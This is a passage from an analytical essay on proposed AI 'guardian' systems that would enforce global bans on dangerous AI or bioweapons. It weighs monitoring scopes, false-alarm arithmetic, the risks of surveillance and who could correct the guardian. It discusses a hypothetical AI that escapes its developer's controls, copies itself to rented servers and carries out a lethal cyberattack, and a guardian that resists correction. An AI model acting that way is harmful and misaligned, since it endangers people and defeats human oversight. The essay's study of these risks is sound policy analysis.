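More recent proposals would require less monitoring. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (July 2025), the AI alignment researcher Eric Neyman proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that would only keep the peace. It would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and rival superintelligences, and leave ordinary murders to national police. He promises "minimally intrusive surveillance" and guesses that watching for bioterrorism would be only a little harder than watching for an invasion. Much depends on that guess, because a bioterrorist may need only a laboratory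 bench, whereas an invasion needs columns of tanks. A similar guardian appears in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a fictional scenario about rival AI systems in which an AI called Consensus-1 enforces a treaty.

### From Hamilton to surveillance

Hamilton's argument might seem to lead to the freedom tag. If an authority can enforce a law without war only by binding individuals, and can enforce it against them only by knowing what they do, a guardian would have to watch them.

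But Hamilton was writing about punishment after a breach. His tax collector had to know which merchant owed the duty, and a court needed evidence against that merchant. A guardian that blocks the act beforehand may not need to identify anyone or gather evidence against them. If a chip blocks the training of a model above the legal limit, nobody has to find out who tried. Similarly, the customs officers whom Congress allowed to hold cargoes off Charleston in 1833 had to watch only the ships and did not need a jury.

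Blocking can also stop people whom punishment would not deter. This reason for prevention is independent of Hamilton's, because it would hold even if governments were as easy to punish as merchants.

The problem of force returns when a government resists. Suppose the guardian sends the command to shut down a data centre, but the government has disconnected the controls and posted soldiers at the gate. The guardian must then give up or use force against a state. Neyman expects a warning to be enough in most cases, since a government would know it could not win. If the government went ahead anyway, his night watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. This assumes that the guardian is much stronger than any army. Clark and Sohn hoped to give their Peace Force the same advantage by disarming every country first.

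The most dangerous period would come before the guardian was that strong. In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) point out that using an American AI to stop China from building its own might be an act of war, and that a rival might launch a nuclear attack to stop anyone from finishing such a system. They think a UN agency able to enforce a ban on dangerous AI would need the power to use force, possibly including nuclear weapons, which would make it in effect a world government with one task.

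Neyman would have the United States and China agree on the guardian's duties before anyone builds it, and let each check that the builders have kept to the agreement. He accepts that China might insist on an exception for Taiwan. The permanent members of the Security Council similarly protected themselves when they left government weapons staff out of Resolution 1540. A Taiwan exception might make the guardian acceptable to China, but it would also permit one of the wars the guardian was supposed to prevent.

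### Four scopes and five violators

A guardian could watch governments, chokepoints, suspects or everyone. Suspects here are people against whom there is some specific evidence, such as a tip from a colleague or an unusual purchase. The right scope depends on who might break the ban and what they would need to do it.

| Violator | Watching governments | Watching chokepoints | Watching suspects | Watching everyone |
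|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A state** | Catches troop movements and most large programmes | Catches a programme that needs scarce materials, unless the state makes or has hidden its own | Catches it only if an insider talks | Catches it only if the state lets the guardian watch its staff |
| **A company** | Misses it unless the government is involved | Catches a very large training run | Catches it after a tip or a suspicious order | Probably catches it |
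| **Forty people** | Misses them unless they work for the government | Catches them if they need many chips or uranium, but not if they need only ordinary equipment | Catches them if one of them talks or makes a mistake | Probably catches them |
| **One person** | Misses the person | Usually misses the person | Misses anyone who has attracted no attention | Catches the person if the preparations look different from lawful work |
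| **An AI agent acting without instructions** | Misses it | Catches it if it needs monitored chips | Catches it only if someone notices what it is doing | Misses it unless the guardian also watches computers |

An AI guardian could monitor governments alone if no one else could break the ban and few governments wanted to. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty against superintelligence might need little enforcement, because no state would gain by building one if it trusted the others not to. This argument depends on every leader believing that superintelligence would also endanger its owner. A leader who expected to control it would have a very strong motive to cheat.

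Monitoring chokepoints such as AI chips catches more violators while leaving most people alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that if the major powers tracked every AI chip, a secret data centre would become much less likely. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would allow only member countries to own chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* would go further and gather most of the computing power used for advanced AI in a few secure sites under an international organisation. A guardian with this scope could be quite simple, since it would mostly count chips and check records of what they had computed.

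For now, this would cover the training of models beyond the best existing ones, though it will cover less of AI as training costs fall. It would not cover someone growing a dangerous virus. A guardian that had to stop one person with ordinary equipment would need to watch people, or at least the equipment in every laboratory. Even then, cameras might not be enough, because a student growing a dangerous virus may look much like one growing a harmless virus.

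Monitoring every person would not catch every violator, because a violator could be an AI system. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), describe a hypothetical case in which an AI system escapes its developer's controls, copies itself to rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. Bostrom notes that freedom tags could record everything people type and see on their screens, but an AI on a rented server needs neither a keyboard nor a screen. The companies that own the servers are much better placed to find it. In the hypothetical case, countries delete all the copies. A smaller model hidden on thousands of home computers would be harder to find, and searching for it would intrude on people who had done nothing wrong.

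If the forty people in the hidden laboratory work for their government, universal surveillance adds less than it seems to, because the government can tell them to take off their tags. Forty missing recordings in one building would be a useful clue, but the guardian would still have to get past the guards to see what was inside.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a guardian watches 8 billion people and wrongly reports one innocent person in a million each year. It would raise 8,000 false alarms a year. If there are also 100 real plots a year, each by one person, and the guardian catches 99 of them, then 99 of its 8,099 alarms would be true, or about 1 in 80.

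These figures are close to those in Bostrom's paper. He mentions that frightened states might jail anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Here each person reported has a 1.2 percent chance of being a plotter, so a state using that threshold would jail all 8,099. Bostrom also expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

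Changing the assumptions changes the result a great deal:

| Whom the guardian watches | False alarms a year | Plots caught | Share of alarms that are true | Plots missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with 100 plots | 8,000 | 99 | 1 in 82 | 1 |
| Everyone, with 10 plots | 8,000 | About 10 | 1 in 809 | 0.1 on average |
| Everyone, with 8,000 plots | 8,000 | 7,920 | 1 in 2 | 80 |
| Everyone, with 100 plots and one false alarm per 10,000 people | 800,000 | 99 | 1 in 8,082 | 1 |
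| 10 million people with relevant skills, who are behind 80 of the 100 plots | 10 | 79 | 8 in 9 | 21 |

The row with 8,000 plots assumes that one person in a million tries each year, which is roughly Bostrom's guess about how many people have the motive. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to him, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. If so, wide monitoring is less necessary, and a larger share of its alarms are false. With the narrower scope in the last row, nearly all the alarms are true, but 21 plots succeed.

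One false alarm per million people a year is also an extremely demanding standard. A guardian that made 1,000 judgements a day about each of 8 billion people would make almost 3 × 10¹⁵ judgements a year. To raise only 8,000 false alarms, it could make one in every 365 billion judgements.

For the weapons that worry Bostrom most, missed plots matter more than false alarms. If the guardian has an independent 1 percent chance of missing each of 100 plots a year, it has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing at least one that year. Civilisation may survive that if each plot could destroy only one city, terrible as the loss would be, but catching 99 percent of plots is not enough if a single one could kill billions. To bring the yearly risk down to 1 percent, the guardian would have to miss no more than about one plot in 10,000. A system that sensitive would probably raise more false alarms.

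The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. Eight thousand false alarms a year is about 22 a day worldwide, and if each led only to a polite visit, few people would notice. A second check would also help. If it cleared 99 percent of the innocent people and 1 percent of the plotters, 80 innocent people and 98 plotters would remain, so more than half of the remaining suspects would be guilty.

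The second check has to be independent of the first. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shop's security video. A witness had also picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had seen the thief only in the same video. He spent about 30 hours in custody. An officer who sees only the recording that the guardian flagged might make the same kind of mistake.

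### Cheap and possibly private

Bostrom estimates that if a freedom tag and its monitoring cost $140 a year per person, covering everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year, less than half of what governments spend on their armed forces. He thinks the system might save money overall by preventing ordinary crimes.

An AI guardian might also intrude less than human police or informers. If people saw only the recordings that raised an alarm, then in the example above no human would see anything about 99.9999 percent of the population in a given year. The guardian could delete all other recordings immediately. Bostrom's version blurs intimate images and hides names and faces unless an investigation needs them, and both AI and human supervisors watch for abuse by the officers.

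These protections are worth having, but they depend on whoever controls the system. A new government could keep the recordings instead of deleting them, or set the software to look for something else. People may also behave differently under permanent observation, even if no human is watching. Bostrom expects them to become more guarded and conventional.

Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale in Xinjiang, China, where police use a system that combines data from cameras, phones and checkpoints. According to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and placed another 706 in criminal detention. About ten million people lived in southern Xinjiang, so a guardian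 with one false alarm per million people a year would have reported ten innocent people that year. The Xinjiang system found the people the authorities were looking for, such as those who were devoutly religious or used certain phone apps, so better software would not have helped most of those detained.

Informers can protect the public from surveillance by staying silent, and officers can do so by looking away, as many Germans did when Allied inspectors came looking for hidden weapons. A dictator who wants to find every dissident needs thousands of willing helpers, but he would need far fewer with an AI that watches everybody and never refuses an order. This is a strong reason to prefer a guardian that watches chips or dangerous materials, because a dictator could learn very little from a register of chips about who opposes him.

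The capture of a worldwide guardian would also be harder to reverse than the capture of one government. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or interest group took over a global authority, it might never let anyone try an alternative. People could no longer flee abroad or get help from a freer country. Turchin also worries that officials of what he calls a "mafia-state" might use the system for their own profit.

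Bostrom replies to such worries that a system of universal surveillance would take years to build, while a newly published discovery might give only days of warning. States could therefore build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that this would make oppression more likely, because a bad government could turn the system on. The argument works better for controls on materials and equipment than for surveillance of people. Governments can prepare to check orders for dangerous DNA or to cut off rented servers without first making anyone wear a camera.

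### Whether a guardian is easier to build than a good AI

Goertzel assumed that a limited guardian would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely guide humanity's future. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the institute that later became MIRI, disagreed in 2012. According to Turchin and colleagues, they objected that making the guardian safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI.

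The builders of a guardian would have to state its goals correctly, make sure that it kept them, and stop it from resisting correction, although it would be powerful enough to overrule governments. They would avoid only one problem that the builders of a fully beneficial AI would face, which is deciding what a good future looks like. Even a limited task such as "prevent war" needs careful definition, because an AI could prevent war by locking everyone indoors.

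Goertzel did not expect his AI Nanny to become greedy for power, because he considered such greed a trait of human psychology. He thought the hardest problem was keeping an AI's goals stable while it made itself much more intelligent, so he would have given the Nanny a strong inhibition against rapid self-improvement. But for 200 years the Nanny would also have to stop anyone from building a more intelligent AI. If a secret project got ahead of it, the inhibition would prevent it from catching up.

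Neyman, by contrast, would have his night watchman keep improving itself so that other AIs could safely become more capable too. It would therefore face the difficulty that Goertzel wanted to avoid. Neyman does not claim to solve this, since his proposal is for a world where people already know how to build AI they can trust. In that world, Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection would no longer hold, but the builders could also make an AI with much broader benefits. The reason to choose a night watchman would then be political, because rival powers might agree on peace when they could not agree on anything else.

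Turchin accepted the objection and dropped superintelligence from his plan. His AI police would be easier to control, but without superior intelligence it would need the backing of a powerful state, which he expected to take over the world first. He called this plan dangerous and possibly immoral, and said he was describing it without recommending it.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to a guardian that has to outthink and overpower everyone, and much less to software that checks chip records or screens DNA orders. Such software can raise an alarm or lock a machine, but it cannot force a government to open a laboratory.

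### Who could judge the guardian

Goertzel gave the AI Nanny two safeguards against its own mistakes. It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand, and it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. He conceded that it might misunderstand this instruction too. One critic asked what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it was too late to undo it, and his entire answer was "Oops."

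The builders might also hide a command that made the guardian obey only them. Goertzel replied that they would be afraid to, because people who suspected such a command might capture and torture them for the password. That fear is poor protection against a government that guards its engineers. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, is better because engineers from rival countries would have reason to look for a hidden command.

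In Neyman's proposal, a group of people or AIs would settle disputes about the guardian's duties, much as courts interpret laws. He also suggests dividing the guardian into systems that check one another, so that one decides what to do, another confirms that the rules allow it, and a third carries it out. This would help only if the systems did not share a flaw. If the same company trained all three by the same method, they might make the same mistake.

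Changing the guardian's duties would require a consensus of the major powers. This would stop one country from taking over the guardian by amending its rules. But it would also give each power a veto like those in the Security Council, so a power that benefited from an error could block attempts to fix it.

Courts like those Clark and Sohn proposed could help check the guardian. Someone whose laboratory it had locked could ask for an injunction, as Sohn's 1960 scheme allowed against inspectors. With 8,099 alarms a year, each of Sohn's eight regional courts would hear about a thousand cases, or roughly four every working day. That would be a heavy load for three judges, but more judges could manage it. If the guardian raised 800,000 alarms a year, each court would have to decide 400 cases a day, and its approval would be almost no check on the guardian.

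The judges would also need evidence. A guardian that blocks an act before it happens may have only a prediction. Publishing the reasons for a block could show plotters how to avoid detection, but keeping the evidence secret would leave a suspect in Yassin Kadi's position, unable to answer the accusation. A court could let a security-cleared lawyer see the secret material on the suspect's behalf, as some countries already do, though the lawyer usually cannot discuss it with the client.

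Even a fair judgment would have to be carried out. Fisher thought governments obey courts because officials care about the next case and about the system as a whole. Nobody can count on an AI to have such concerns unless its builders succeed in instilling them, so a court could rely on the guardian's obedience only if the problem that Muehlhauser and Salamon described had been solved.

A safer design would limit what the guardian could do alone. It might be able to lock a machine for only three days unless a court renewed the lock, so in a real emergency the court would have to act within that time. Human officers would still carry out arrests and searches, and could refuse an unlawful order. But when the guardian found the forty people in the hidden laboratory, it would have to ask their country's police to go in, and the same police might be guarding the laboratory.
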